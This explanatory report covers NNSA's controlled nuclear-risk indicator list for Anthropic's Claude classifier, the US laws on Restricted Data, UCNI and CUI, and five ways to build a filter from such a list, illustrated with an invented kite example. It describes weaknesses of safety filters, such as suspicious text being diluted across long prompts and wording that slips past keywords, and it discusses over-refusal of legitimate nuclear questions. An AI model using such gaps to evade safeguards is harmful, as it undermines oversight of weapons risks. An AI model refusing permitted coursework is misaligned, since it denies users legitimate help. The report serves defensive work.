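# Screening AI Conversations with Government Lists of Hazard Indicators

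## Why a government agency wrote a list for a chatbot company

An indicator list names topics and technical details that suggest a conversation concerns a hazardous activity. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave such a list to Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and for countering their spread. Anthropic used the list to build a model, called a classifier, that labels conversations on nuclear subjects as concerning or benign. The classifier was already running on part of Claude's traffic when Anthropic announced it in August 2025.

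Governments usually protect knowledge of nuclear weapons by limiting who may see it. But a chatbot company's engineers need to read whatever goes into its product, and most of them have no security clearance. In October 2025, WIRED described the list as "controlled but not classified", meaning that rules restrict who may see and share it, but people without clearances can work with it.

### One physics, several uses

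Reactors and bombs both get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Each split releases neutrons that can split further atoms. This chain reaction runs at a steady rate in a power station but grows explosively in a weapon. Research reactors rely on the same science to make many of the radioactive substances that doctors use to find and treat cancer. Knowledge like this, with both peaceful and harmful applications, is usually called "dual-use". The *AI-Nuclear Workstream* of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of the most advanced AI, likewise contrasts the promise of AI for clean energy and medicine with its misuse by people who want to cause harm.

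The overlap extends to materials. Some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which a weapon maker could also use, and NNSA pays to convert them to less enriched fuel, according to *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the Department of Energy's fiscal year 2027 budget request for that work.

People ask chatbots about nuclear technology for legitimate reasons. A student asks what a moderator does in a reactor, a hospital physicist asks about shielding, and a policy analyst asks how inspectors would notice a country cheating on a treaty. Much of the vocabulary in these questions would also appear in a weapons programme. Anthropic wrote that a model that is too cautious might refuse to help with nuclear engineering coursework, while one that is too permissive could help someone dangerous. Some of the people who use the most alarming terms work for the government, and a chatbot that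 refused questions because they mentioned plutonium would be of little use to a nuclear scientist. In early 2025, Anthropic took part in an event at which scientists from several of the Energy Department's national laboratories tried Claude on real research problems from their own fields.

### What each side could not see

Anthropic's work on biology shows how far a company can get with private help. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that staff at the consultancy Deloitte had written 33 questions about biological weapons for its Claude 4 models. Anthropic also ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire such a weapon, some with Claude's help and some with only the internet. Deloitte graded the plans.

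In the same report, Anthropic says that it does not run its own tests of Claude on nuclear topics. Grading such tests requires knowing the right answers, and many of the people who know them work under secrecy rules. If Claude gave a detailed answer to a question about weapon design, an engineer at the company could not tell whether it was correct, completely wrong, or wrong in a way that a competent physicist could easily fix. Asking an official would not settle it either, because confirming a correct answer would reveal the secret.

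The company also can't treat all public information as safe. The CITP Blog's *AI "Born Secret"?*, a Princeton essay on nuclear secrecy law and AI, cites the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. It wanted to suppress what he had assembled from open sources. A chatbot is good at this kind of assembly, so a rule that let through every published fact would miss much of what worries the government.

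NNSA's nonproliferation programmes exist to deny adversaries weapons-usable "material, technology, and expertise", as the Department of Energy puts it in its budget request, and a chatbot could provide the last of these. The department also warns in the request that adversaries could use AI to lower the barriers to proliferation and to conceal their efforts. NNSA had the knowledge to recognise hazardous conversations, but it does not see what people type into Claude, and Anthropic had a duty to protect its users' data from everyone, including its government partner.

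The agency was also short of equipment. In its bid for money from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computers, NNSA says that limited infrastructure prevents it from evaluating AI models quickly for nuclear threats, according to the fund's summary, *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. NNSA has this problem even though it leads the testing of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk on behalf of the whole US government, according to the Department of Energy's *AI* page.

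A description of what to look for can be specific enough to guide an engineer without revealing the secrets behind it. The obvious alternatives all have drawbacks. If Anthropic had given conversations to NNSA, a nuclear weapons agency would have been reading the chats of people who had done nothing wrong. If NNSA had briefed a few Anthropic employees with clearances on its secrets, they could not have put what they learned into a commercial product that colleagues without clearances maintain. Anthropic later wrote that bridging the gap between a national security agency and a private company was harder than any of the technical work.

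### From the first tests to the list

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of the partnership. Its Claude 4 report dates the formal agreement to February 2024, while its August 2025 announcement gives April. The later date probably refers to the start of testing, since, according to an earlier Anthropic post, NNSA and the national laboratories began evaluating one of its models in a Top Secret environment in April 2024.

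Top Secret is the highest of the three US classification levels. Testing Claude at that level meant installing it on computers cleared for Top Secret material. Anthropic used its existing partnership with the cloud company Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use. The secure setting matters because a tester's questions can reveal as much as the answers. A weapons expert who typed a pointed question into the public version of Claude would show the company, and anyone who later saw its records, which details an expert considers important.

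The public learned of the work in November 2024 from Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. NNSA experts had been "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it fail to find its weaknesses. They then tested its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot planned to run through February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a Top Secret environment. Marina Favaro, who led the company's national security policy, told Axios that industry was ahead in building such models but that the government had expertise needed to evaluate them for certain risks. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, called the agency "uniquely situated" to evaluate them.

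NNSA had already requested money in its fiscal 2025 budget to red team both open-source and commercial AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI gave the agency 120 days to develop the ability to test models rapidly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks, the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* reports. That deadline fell in late February 2025, just as the pilot was due to end and after Donald Trump had taken office. Axios had asked in November whether such partnerships would survive the transition, but this one lasted long enough to produce the list.

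Neither side has published what the tests found. In its March 2025 post *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, Anthropic explained that the government did the red teaming itself because information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive. Besides the model, Anthropic provided what it had learned about finding and reducing risks in other fields, which NNSA adapted to the nuclear case. As late as May 2025, Anthropic wrote that NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance. The company may well have known roughly how its models had scored without knowing which answers had worried the testers.

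Anthropic says that after that year of red teaming, the two sides began to develop safeguards together, and that NNSA's list of indicators drew on what its testers had learned. The date when NNSA gave Anthropic the list is not public, but the order of events suggests the spring or summer of 2025.

Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21. It had labelled about 96 percent of made-up test conversations correctly, and the company promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that the tool could tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy probing for weapons secrets. This somewhat overstates its ability, because the classifier works on text, and a scientist and a spy can type the same sentence. The partnership later ran into trouble for unrelated reasons, and Exchange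 Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* reported that by March 2026 the Energy Department was reviewing all its uses of Anthropic's technology.

### What an indicator is

The list is not public and has been described only briefly, so outsiders cannot judge how long or detailed it is. Anthropic calls it a curated set of nuclear risk indicators, which NNSA designed to distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from benign ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to WIRED, the indicators are specific topics and technical details.

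Press coverage has sometimes been unclear about what the list contains. Axios wrote of a "list of synthetic prompts", but synthetic prompts are messages written for testing, whereas indicators describe what to look for in any message. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* distinguishes the two, reporting that the classifier was based on the list and checked with more than 300 synthetic prompts.

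Suppose a country has outlawed the humming kite, which is loud enough to keep a whole valley awake. Ordinary kites remain legal and popular, and children build them and weather stations fly them. Newspapers still argue about the ban. Blocking every message that contains the words "humming kite" would be the simplest way to catch illegal builders, but it would also block messages from newspapers and schoolchildren, and it would miss any builder who wrote "sail" instead.

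The country's kite inspectors can do better, because they have built humming kites in a locked workshop. They know that every builder has trouble spacing the reeds along the frame, which drown each other out unless the gaps between them are right. Owners of legal kites have no reason to care about this. One entry on the inspectors' list might therefore be "asks how far apart to set reeds on a frame that flies".

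| Message | Banned words "humming kite" | Indicator on reed spacing |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil asks when parliament banned the humming kite | Stopped | Passes |
| A parent asks which string suits a child's first kite | Passes | Passes |
| A curator asks how to dust the museum's humming kite | Stopped | Passes |
| A builder asks how far apart the reeds should sit on a "sail" | Passes | Flagged |

An indicator is evidence, not proof. An accordion repairer might ask a question about reeds much like the builder's, so a sensible reader would weigh the rest of the conversation. The inspectors' entry also depends on knowledge that outsiders lack. Someone who had never built a humming kite would probably have guessed that reed size was the thing to watch, and would have spent months flagging the wrong people. The entry contains no instructions, but anyone who reads it learns where builders get stuck,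 so the inspectors have good reason to be careful about who sees it.

### Labels, actions and mistakes

A classifier only attaches a label. Anthropic compares its own to the one used in an email spam filter. The company still has to decide how to act on the label, for example by blocking the reply, passing the conversation to a reviewer or just keeping count. A filter is the classifier together with that action, so two companies could use the same classifier in very different filters.

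Classifiers miss some offenders and flag some law-abiding people. Suppose that 50 builders of humming kites and 1,000 law-abiding kite flyers write to the chatbot. If the classifier flags 45 of the builders, its detection rate is 90 percent. If it also flags 20 of the law-abiding flyers, those 20 are false positives, and the false-positive rate is 2 percent. Over-blocking begins when the filter refuses or degrades service to such people. The inspectors could raise the detection rate by flagging every mention of a reed, but they would also flag many accordion players.

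The two kinds of mistake are easy to confuse. The classifier's 5.2 percent error rate referred to harmful test conversations that it had let through. Axios's story about the August announcement first described these as benign conversations mistaken for harmful ones, and Axios had to correct it.

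## How a list can be controlled without being classified

"Controlled but not classified" could refer to several bodies of law, which differ on who may read a document and what happens to someone who leaks it. Anthropic wrote only that NNSA developed the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company's team. Public accounts of the list, including Anthropic's, do not give its marking, so outsiders cannot tell which rules apply. The rules are public, though, and show what each kind of control would mean for a company.

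### Restricted Data

The strictest category is Restricted Data, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Read literally, this definition includes how an ordinary nuclear power station works, but the government has declassified most of that information. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the Department of Energy lists subjects it generally presumes to be unclassified, such as basic science, medicine and civilian power reactors. It presumes that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data.

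Most government secrets become secret when an official decides they should, but Restricted Data is classified automatically. If a physicist works out a protected detail without ever seeing a government document, that detail is still legally classified. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

Under the department's rules, new information that fits the definition counts as classified until the director of the Office of Classification rules on it. The director considers, among other things, how widely known the information is, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group develop a weapon, and whether the public would benefit from its release. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify it.

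Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that someone generated privately, without a government contract, and the decision must be in writing. The department then announces the decision in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, but need not reveal details. This procedure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the information was secret from the moment it was created.

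To read Restricted Data, a person needs a clearance and a "need to know", meaning their official work requires that particular information. The Energy Department issues L clearances for Restricted Data at the Confidential level and Q clearances for the Secret and Top Secret levels, according to the Department of Defense's *Classification* (2020), a chapter of its nuclear weapons handbook. Even a Q clearance does not give access to everything, because the department keeps some subjects, including improvised nuclear devices, in separate compartments.

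These regulations may not last in their present form. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule that would have ended them after five years unless the Secretary extended them. The department withdrew the rule in July after objections, according to Foley's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but left open a companion proposal with the same aim. The definition of Restricted Data would remain even if the regulations expired, because Congress wrote it into the Act.

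### National security information

Most other government secrets, such as war plans and the identities of spies, are national security information. Officials classify it under an executive order, using the same three levels, and set a date when it will normally become public. Restricted Data, by contrast, stays classified until the Energy Department decides otherwise.

If NNSA's list had fallen into either category, Anthropic's uncleared engineers could not have used it. The remaining categories cover unclassified information.

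### Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information

Section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Energy Department restrict some unclassified government information about its nuclear defence programmes. The department calls this information Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, or UCNI. It can concern the design of certain nuclear facilities, the security of facilities and materials, or nuclear weapons. As the regulation is worded, weapons information qualifies only if it was once Restricted Data.

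Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*, officials may use the label only if they find that releasing a document could reasonably be expected to cause serious harm by significantly increasing the likelihood that someone would illegally produce a nuclear weapon or steal or sabotage nuclear material. Basic scientific information is exempt.

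A document that anyone can find in a library or with an ordinary web search cannot be UCNI either. But this exemption covers only the document, so the same information can still be UCNI in another document that is not widely available. A sentence that anyone can quote from a textbook might therefore be controlled when it appears in an unpublished government list.

### Controlled Unclassified Information

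UCNI is one category of Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), a much larger system that replaced older labels such as the Defense Department's "For Official Use Only". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) sets common rules for unclassified information that agencies must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. CUI also includes information such as tax records and some personal data.

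A company usually takes on these duties through its contract or agreement with an agency. In June 2026, federal procurement officials proposed common rules on protecting CUI and reporting incidents for all government contractors. Such duties had traditionally applied to defence contractors, and the proposal would extend them to civilian agencies' contractors, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Contractors that handle CUI would have to meet a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171, according to the law firm Skadden (2026).

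Clark Hill's *New ISOO Guidance Requires Clearer Contract Direction on CUI* (2026) reports that in September the office that oversees CUI told agencies to include specific marking and safeguarding guidance in every contract that requires access to it. Whether such requirements would bind a company in Anthropic's position depends on its agreement with the agency, which might not be an ordinary contract.

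### Export-controlled nuclear technology

Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations limits the help that Americans can give to nuclear programmes abroad. It applies to a company's own know-how as well as the government's. Explaining that know-how to a foreign engineer can count as an export, even in the company's California office. The department has given general permission for many transfers to friendly countries, but others need specific approval from the Secretary of Energy. Published information is exempt, so the rules would restrict an indicator list only if it revealed technology that was not already public.

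### Access, marking and penalties

The table compares the five categories. Its civil fines are the 2025 maximums from the Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024). They probably still apply, because the White House budget office told agencies in April 2026 that it had cancelled that year's adjustment, according to AIHA's *DOL Cancels This Year's Inflation Adjustment to Civil Penalties* (2026).

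| Category | Who may see it | Marking | Storage | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | People with an Energy Department clearance, or its equivalent elsewhere, and a need to know | Level, category and a warning that cites the Atomic Energy Act | Approved safes and computers cleared for that level | Up to life in prison for disclosure intended to injure the United States; civil fines up to $187,668 for the department's contractors |
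| National security information | People with a clearance for that level and a need to know | Level and declassification instructions | Approved safes and computers cleared for that level | Prosecution, dismissal or loss of clearance; the same civil fines for the department's contractors |
| UCNI | People with a need to know who belong to an eligible group, such as federal employees or members of an organisation that has a formal agreement with the government | "Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information" on the front and on inside pages | A locked drawer or cabinet, or a secured area; encryption for electronic transmission | Civil fines up to $337,966 per violation; criminal penalties |
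| Other CUI | People who need it for a lawful government purpose | "CUI" or "Controlled" at the top of the page | A controlled space where others cannot see or reach it | Depend on the law behind the category; otherwise mainly administrative |
| Export-controlled nuclear technology | US citizens and permanent residents; other people if the rules or the Secretary allow it | None prescribed | None prescribed | Civil fines up to $127,973 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately; criminal penalties |

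The maximum civil fine is much higher for UCNI than for classified information, but the criminal penalties for leaking Restricted Data are far heavier, and a company would probably worry more about those. A civil fine does not always require intent, because the UCNI rules treat a negligent transfer to the wrong person as unauthorised dissemination.

### A secret assembled from public facts

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland that explained the hydrogen bomb. Morland had worked out the explanation by interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees. The government argued that even though the science was publicly available, the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another" (quoted on the CITP Blog). The judge had misgivings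 but granted a preliminary injunction that blocked publication while the case continued.

No appeals court ruled on whether the ban was lawful. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published Morland's article soon afterwards. *United States v. Progressive* is the best-known case on "born secret" information, but it produced only a temporary order from a trial judge, which does not bind other courts.

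Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton argue in their CITP Blog essay that the same reasoning could apply to chatbots. If a model combined public sources into instructions for building a nuclear weapon, its answer might be Restricted Data even though the model had no access to secret documents. The company that runs the model might then have illegally communicated Restricted Data.

The Act's criminal provisions require intent to injure the United States, or at least reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. In the *Progressive* case, the judge seemed to infer the publisher's "reason to believe" from the information's potential for harm. Zhang and Henderson suggest that an AI company could be in a weaker position than the magazine if it had publicly warned, as Anthropic had, that its models might help people build such weapons.

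They also consider models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can be downloaded by anyone. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers could be "born secret". Filtering is much harder when the weights are public. If people could retrieve nuclear secrets from the weights, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data, and the company could not take back the copies people had downloaded.

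Zhang and Henderson seem too confident in seeing a high chance that a company would be liable for such answers. The *Progressive* order is a weak precedent, and a ban on publication raises serious free-speech questions that no higher court has settled in this setting. A company could also argue that its chatbot's answers, being privately generated, are not classified until the Secretary of Energy says so in writing. The government could reply that the Act contains no such condition, and neither side could be sure of winning.

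Still, the uncertainty gives companies another reason to want the government's help in recognising such answers.

### What a list reveals

The same reasoning applies to the list. Under the department's classification rules, harmless facts can become secret through "association", when someone combines two or more of them into a classified statement. A street address and a date are each harmless, but a note that the police will raid that address on that date is not. Facts can also become secret through "compilation", when a large number of similar items gains value because of how someone has selected or arranged them, or because the collection is complete. One sighting of a patrol car reveals little, but a year's record of every patrol shows when a street is unguarded.

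Experts choose the entries on an indicator list. Every entry might appear in a textbook, but no textbook shows which of its thousands of facts a weapons laboratory would watch for. Omissions can be informative too. If a long list left out a subject that amateurs consider crucial, a reader might conclude that it is not crucial.

This is also why officials avoid commenting publicly on supposed nuclear secrets. Someone with access to Restricted Data who sees what looks like a secret on a website must not confirm that it is classified or accurate. A leak does not automatically declassify information. The web contains many conflicting claims about nuclear weapons, and an expert who confirmed one would save a weapon maker the work of testing the others. A list that followed one public account and left out conflicting ones could help a weapon maker in much the same way.

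The Department of Energy warns that an American expert could reveal US technology simply by saying whether a foreign design is viable. The warning appears in its *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2005), a booklet for officials who write or review classified documents.

The department takes similar care with its classification guides, which tell officials what is secret. Some material that includes topics from these guides is unclassified, but agencies must still protect it and share it only with people who have a need to know.

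### From draft to release

NNSA has not described how it prepared its list, but the published rules suggest the steps such a document might go through. Suppose the banned humming kite from the earlier example came under the same rules as nuclear weapons, and the kite inspectors wanted to give a chatbot company a list of 40 indicators.

In their locked workshop, where everyone has a clearance, the inspectors draw on their secret work to list the questions that would worry them. One entry reads "asks about setting reeds nine fingers apart". Nobody has reviewed the draft yet, so the inspectors date it, mark it as a working paper and protect it at the highest level its contents might require. They must have it formally reviewed before it leaves their group, or if they keep it for more than 180 days after the last change.

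Next they remove the secrets. The nine-finger measurement is classified, so they shorten the entry to "asks how far apart to set reeds on a frame that flies". They can put the measurement in a classified addendum, which stays in the workshop.

A trained human classifier then checks the entries against the official guides. Because an indicator list is an unusual document, the guides may not cover everything in it, and the classifier may not make a decision without guidance. If no colleague can find suitable guidance, the question goes to the director of classification, who has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance applies. If it does not, the director must report a decision within 90 days of receiving the document. Until then, the inspectors must protect the document as at least Secret.

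The reviewer also has to consider the 40 entries together. Suppose five of them cover reed spacing, reed material, glue, string tension and launch angle, in the order a builder would face these problems. Each is harmless alone, but together they outline how to build a humming kite. The inspectors might shuffle the entries, make some broader or drop one. If the list still reveals too much, it stays classified and the company does not get it.

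Once the reviewer has found the list unclassified, someone must decide whether it still needs control. For UCNI, a Reviewing Official decides, and must pass a test to get the role and be retested after three years to keep it. The official first checks whether the list is already widely available, then applies the UCNI guidance. If the list qualifies, the official has it marked with a warning, the official's name, the date and the guidance used.

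The inspectors can then send the list to people at the company who qualify, and must tell them how to protect it. Under the UCNI rules, an authorised recipient can pass it to a colleague who also qualifies without asking the inspectors. If the inspectors wanted to approve every reader by name, they would need to write that into their agreement with the company.

### Inside the company

A large AI company employs engineers from many countries, hires outside contractors, and lets a large part of its staff read much of its code. The type of control determines how much of this has to change.

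If the list were classified, almost no foreign engineer could see it, because US clearances normally go only to citizens. Most of their American colleagues would be excluded too. Under the UCNI rules, however, a foreign engineer can qualify for access if the company has a formal agreement with the government and the engineer needs the information for that work, although the Secretary of Energy can impose extra conditions on non-citizens. With other kinds of CUI, the agency can add a marking that excludes foreigners. If the list contained export-controlled technology, the company would have to check each engineer's nationality before showing it to them, and might need the Secretary's permission.

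AI companies often pay other firms to label messages as harmful or harmless to help train or test a classifier. The UCNI rules allow access for members of an organisation that has an agreement with the government, so a labelling firm would probably need its own agreement. A person who does not qualify can apply for "limited access", giving details such as their birthplace and citizenship and explaining why they need the information. An official should answer within 30 days, and the person may not share the information with anyone. This could work for one consultant but would hardly be practical for hundreds of labellers. The company might prefer to keep the list from the labellers and have its own authorised staff label the difficult messages.

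Shared code is probably the easiest place to make a mistake. An engineer who pasted the list into a shared repository would give it to everyone with access, and copies could soon spread to backups and laptops. Under the UCNI rules, staff can make the copies they need for their work, but must mark and protect every copy like the original. They must also use computer systems that meet federal security guidance, and encrypt the list when they send it.

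A careful company would keep the list in a separate store that only authorised staff could open. Its shared code could refer to "entry 12" without repeating that entry's text. The company would need similar rules for bug reports, screenshots and internal messages, and for AI coding assistants, which might copy the list to another company's servers.

It is less clear how the rules apply to the finished classifier. The UCNI regulation covers documents and "material", such as a machine part, that reveals controlled information, but it does not mention trained models. A classifier might not store the list as readable text, but running the classifier could still reveal some of what is on the list.

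### What vagueness costs

The inspectors could avoid most of these restrictions by making the list vaguer. A vague list is easier to share, including with other companies, but worse at distinguishing builders from everyone else. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen with three versions of the reed entry if 50 builders and 1,000 law-abiding kite flyers wrote to the chatbot.

| Entry | Status | Builders flagged | Law-abiding flyers flagged | Share of flags that are builders |
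|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about setting reeds nine fingers apart | Classified | 40 | 2 | 95% |
| Asks how far apart to set reeds on a frame that flies | Controlled but not classified | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| Mentions reeds and kites | Public | 48 | 300 | 14% |

The last column is the classifier's precision, the share of flagged conversations that are concerning. The vaguest entry catches the most builders, but six out of seven people it flags have done nothing wrong.

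The Department of Energy has made public a list at the vague end of this range, a 2005 booklet of hundreds of words, places and names that may indicate Restricted Data. The department tells readers that the booklet will not help them determine what is classified. It asks them to look at the context of each word and, if in doubt, send the document to its experts. The department would rather receive a hundred documents that contain no nuclear secrets than have one that does contain them released by mistake.

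This works because the officials mostly check documents that are already classified, and an unnecessary referral only takes some time. Most chatbot users ask innocent questions, and many of the booklet's terms are common in books about the Cold War, so a filter based on the booklet would flag many history students. Because NNSA restricted access to the list it made for Anthropic, it could presumably include more detail than it would put in a public booklet.

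## How a list of indicators becomes a working filter

Even a precise list can't screen conversations until software can apply it to what people write. For nuclear weapons, Anthropic has described this step in only a few sentences. Its policy and safeguards teams turned NNSA's indicators into a real-time classifier, showed the agency test results and refined the classifier in response. The company has not said what kind of model it used or how it trained the model.

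Anthropic has published far more about its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. Anthropic built both mainly to guard against chemical and biological weapons. The rules that the 2025 paper gives in full concern chemical weapons. The 2026 rules also cover radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists such classifiers as a defence against chemical and biological weapons. None of the report's four categories of catastrophic risk is nuclear. The two papers show how a company can turn rules into a filter, but the nuclear classifier may work differently.

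### From an entry to a threshold

Suppose the chatbot company has received the kite inspectors' list and starts with the entry "asks how far apart to set reeds on a frame that flies". Staff first write it up as a rule, because the entry doesn't make clear whether it covers an answer that gives the spacing when nobody asked, or a toy kite with one reed. The rule might restrict any request for, or explanation of, the spacing of sounding parts on anything that flies. Staff then add a few sample messages that break the rule and, next to it, a list of what is permitted, such as tuning an accordion, discussing the ban or building a silent kite.

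Sharma and colleagues call such a set of rules a constitution. Theirs restricts topics such as purifying restricted chemicals and permits others such as explaining high-school chemistry. It even permits making counterfeit money and planning an assassination, because this classifier was meant to detect only chemical weapons content.

The permitted examples also help the filter catch offenders. A classifier gives each text a score, for example between 0 and 1, and the filter acts when the score passes a threshold. If reed spacing appears only in the forbidden training examples, the kite classifier might give an accordion repairer's question a score of 0.8. To let repairers through, engineers would have to raise the threshold to 0.85, which would also let through a builder whose loosely worded question scores 0.7. With permitted questions about accordions in the training data, repairers might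 score 0.2, and the engineers could lower the threshold to 0.5 and stop the builder. When Sharma and colleagues added training data from the permitted categories, their classifiers' robustness to attacks improved by over 40 percent.

Next, a language model writes example conversations based on the rules. An ordinary chatbot would refuse to write the forbidden ones, so the team used a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It wrote questions for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to each question. Another model removed any refusals. Software then made more examples by translating and rephrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known attacks. The team also added ordinary harmless text collected from contractors rather than from users' chats.

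For nuclear weapons, generating training examples raises a legal problem, because a model that writes forbidden answers might produce Restricted Data. A careful company might generate only questions and train its classifier mainly on what users ask. The model that writes the questions would need to see the rules, so it would have to run on computers approved to hold the list.

Training then adjusts a language model until its scores match the labels. Sharma and colleagues put each user message into a template with a question about whether the dialogue is harmful, and trained the model to complete the answer correctly. The classifiers worked best when the team started from a model not yet trained as a chatbot. The team suspected that a chatbot's habits, such as treating all talk of explosives as harmful, conflict with narrower rules.

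Finally, engineers choose the threshold and the action. The team tried many thresholds and chose those that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within set limits. For example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false-positive rate on a public collection of real multi-turn conversations. When a score exceeded the threshold, the system blocked the message or cut off the answer.

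Developers usually have to revise the first threshold. In early experiments, the team reduced false alarms by finding the subjects that one version wrongly refused, adding them to the permitted list and retraining. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the company can often adjust its classifiers to fix a newly found weakness within one to ten days.

### Five ways to apply the list

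Training a classifier is only one way to use a list. The table shows how five methods might handle the reed entry. The results are invented, and real systems would vary. The first two methods check each message separately, while the other three use the whole conversation.

| Message | Keywords | Similar meaning | Model with written policy | Trained classifier | Internal detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
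| A builder asks how far apart to set reeds on a kite | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| An islander, whose dialect calls reeds "tongues", asks the same about a "sail" | Passes | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| A pupil asks why parliament banned kites with reeds | Flagged | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| An accordion repairer asks how far apart to set reeds | Passes | Flagged | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
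| A thatcher asks how far apart to lay reeds on a roof | Passes | Flagged | Passes | Flagged | Passes |
| A builder who described the frame earlier asks "and how big should the gaps be?" | Passes | Passes | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

Keyword matching here flags any message that contains both "reed" and "kite". It needs no AI model, so it suits very large amounts of text. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes a search of more than 400 million training documents for material related to biological risk. The researchers used a list of about 6,000 terms and sent any document containing at least two of them to a model for closer review. About 90 percent of the documents passed at the keyword stage.

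A keyword list broad enough to catch all the relevant text tends to catch a lot of irrelevant text too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a handwritten list meant to remove stories and essays about AI turning against people. The researchers wanted it to catch all 230 of their labelled examples while removing less than a tenth of the training data. Much of what it caught was technical writing, often because of terms such as "neural networks". Keywords are also a problem when the list is controlled, because the running system has to store the sensitive words themselves.

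Comparing meanings solves the islander's problem. A small model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The filter flags a message if its numbers are close enough to the entry's. But a question about reeds in an accordion is also close to one about reeds on a kite, and "and how big should the gaps be?" is not close to anything in particular. Storing numbers instead of words offers only limited protection, since anyone with the same model could check guesses against them.

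A language model can also apply the written policy directly. OpenAI has released models that take a policy and a piece of text and return a label with their reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them when a danger is changing quickly or when there are too few examples to train a classifier. If the kite inspectors revised an entry in the morning, the filter could apply it by the afternoon. The model can recognise the thatcher's question as harmless even if the policy's writers never thought of thatchers.

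This flexibility can take a lot of time and computing power, OpenAI warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Internally, the company uses smaller classifiers to choose what a similar model examines, and sometimes runs that model in the background so that users don't have to wait. OpenAI has spent up to 16 percent of its total computing on safety reasoning in some launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The running system also has to contain the full policy, including everything sensitive in it.

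A trained classifier does most of this work in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading models. In chemical-weapons tests by Sharma and colleagues, trained classifiers stopped more attacks, refused fewer ordinary users and cost less to run than a larger model given written instructions.

Another Anthropic team got a more mixed result when it looked for weapons-related text in training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) scored several methods by F1, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1. On synthetic documents, a large model with written rules scored 0.96 and a much smaller trained classifier scored 0.94. But on real documents, adding the large model as a second check made the filtering worse. The team suggested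 that real documents differed from the synthetic ones, and that examples may convey a subtle definition of harm better than instructions.

A trained classifier learns from examples rather than storing the list as text, so it may wrongly flag a thatcher's conversation if the only reeds in its examples were in kites and accordions.

The last method uses a probe, a small detector that computes a score from the chatbot's activations. These are the large sets of numbers that a language model already produces as it processes text. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word). A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

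Google has tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks and now uses them in its Gemini chatbot. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, partly because the scores were averaged over the whole prompt. If someone uploads a 300-page book on kites and asks one question about reeds, the question barely changes the average. The team did better with probes that pick out the most suspicious passage, but still needed varied training data. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their other classifiers did, which is closer to the accordion repairer's problem.

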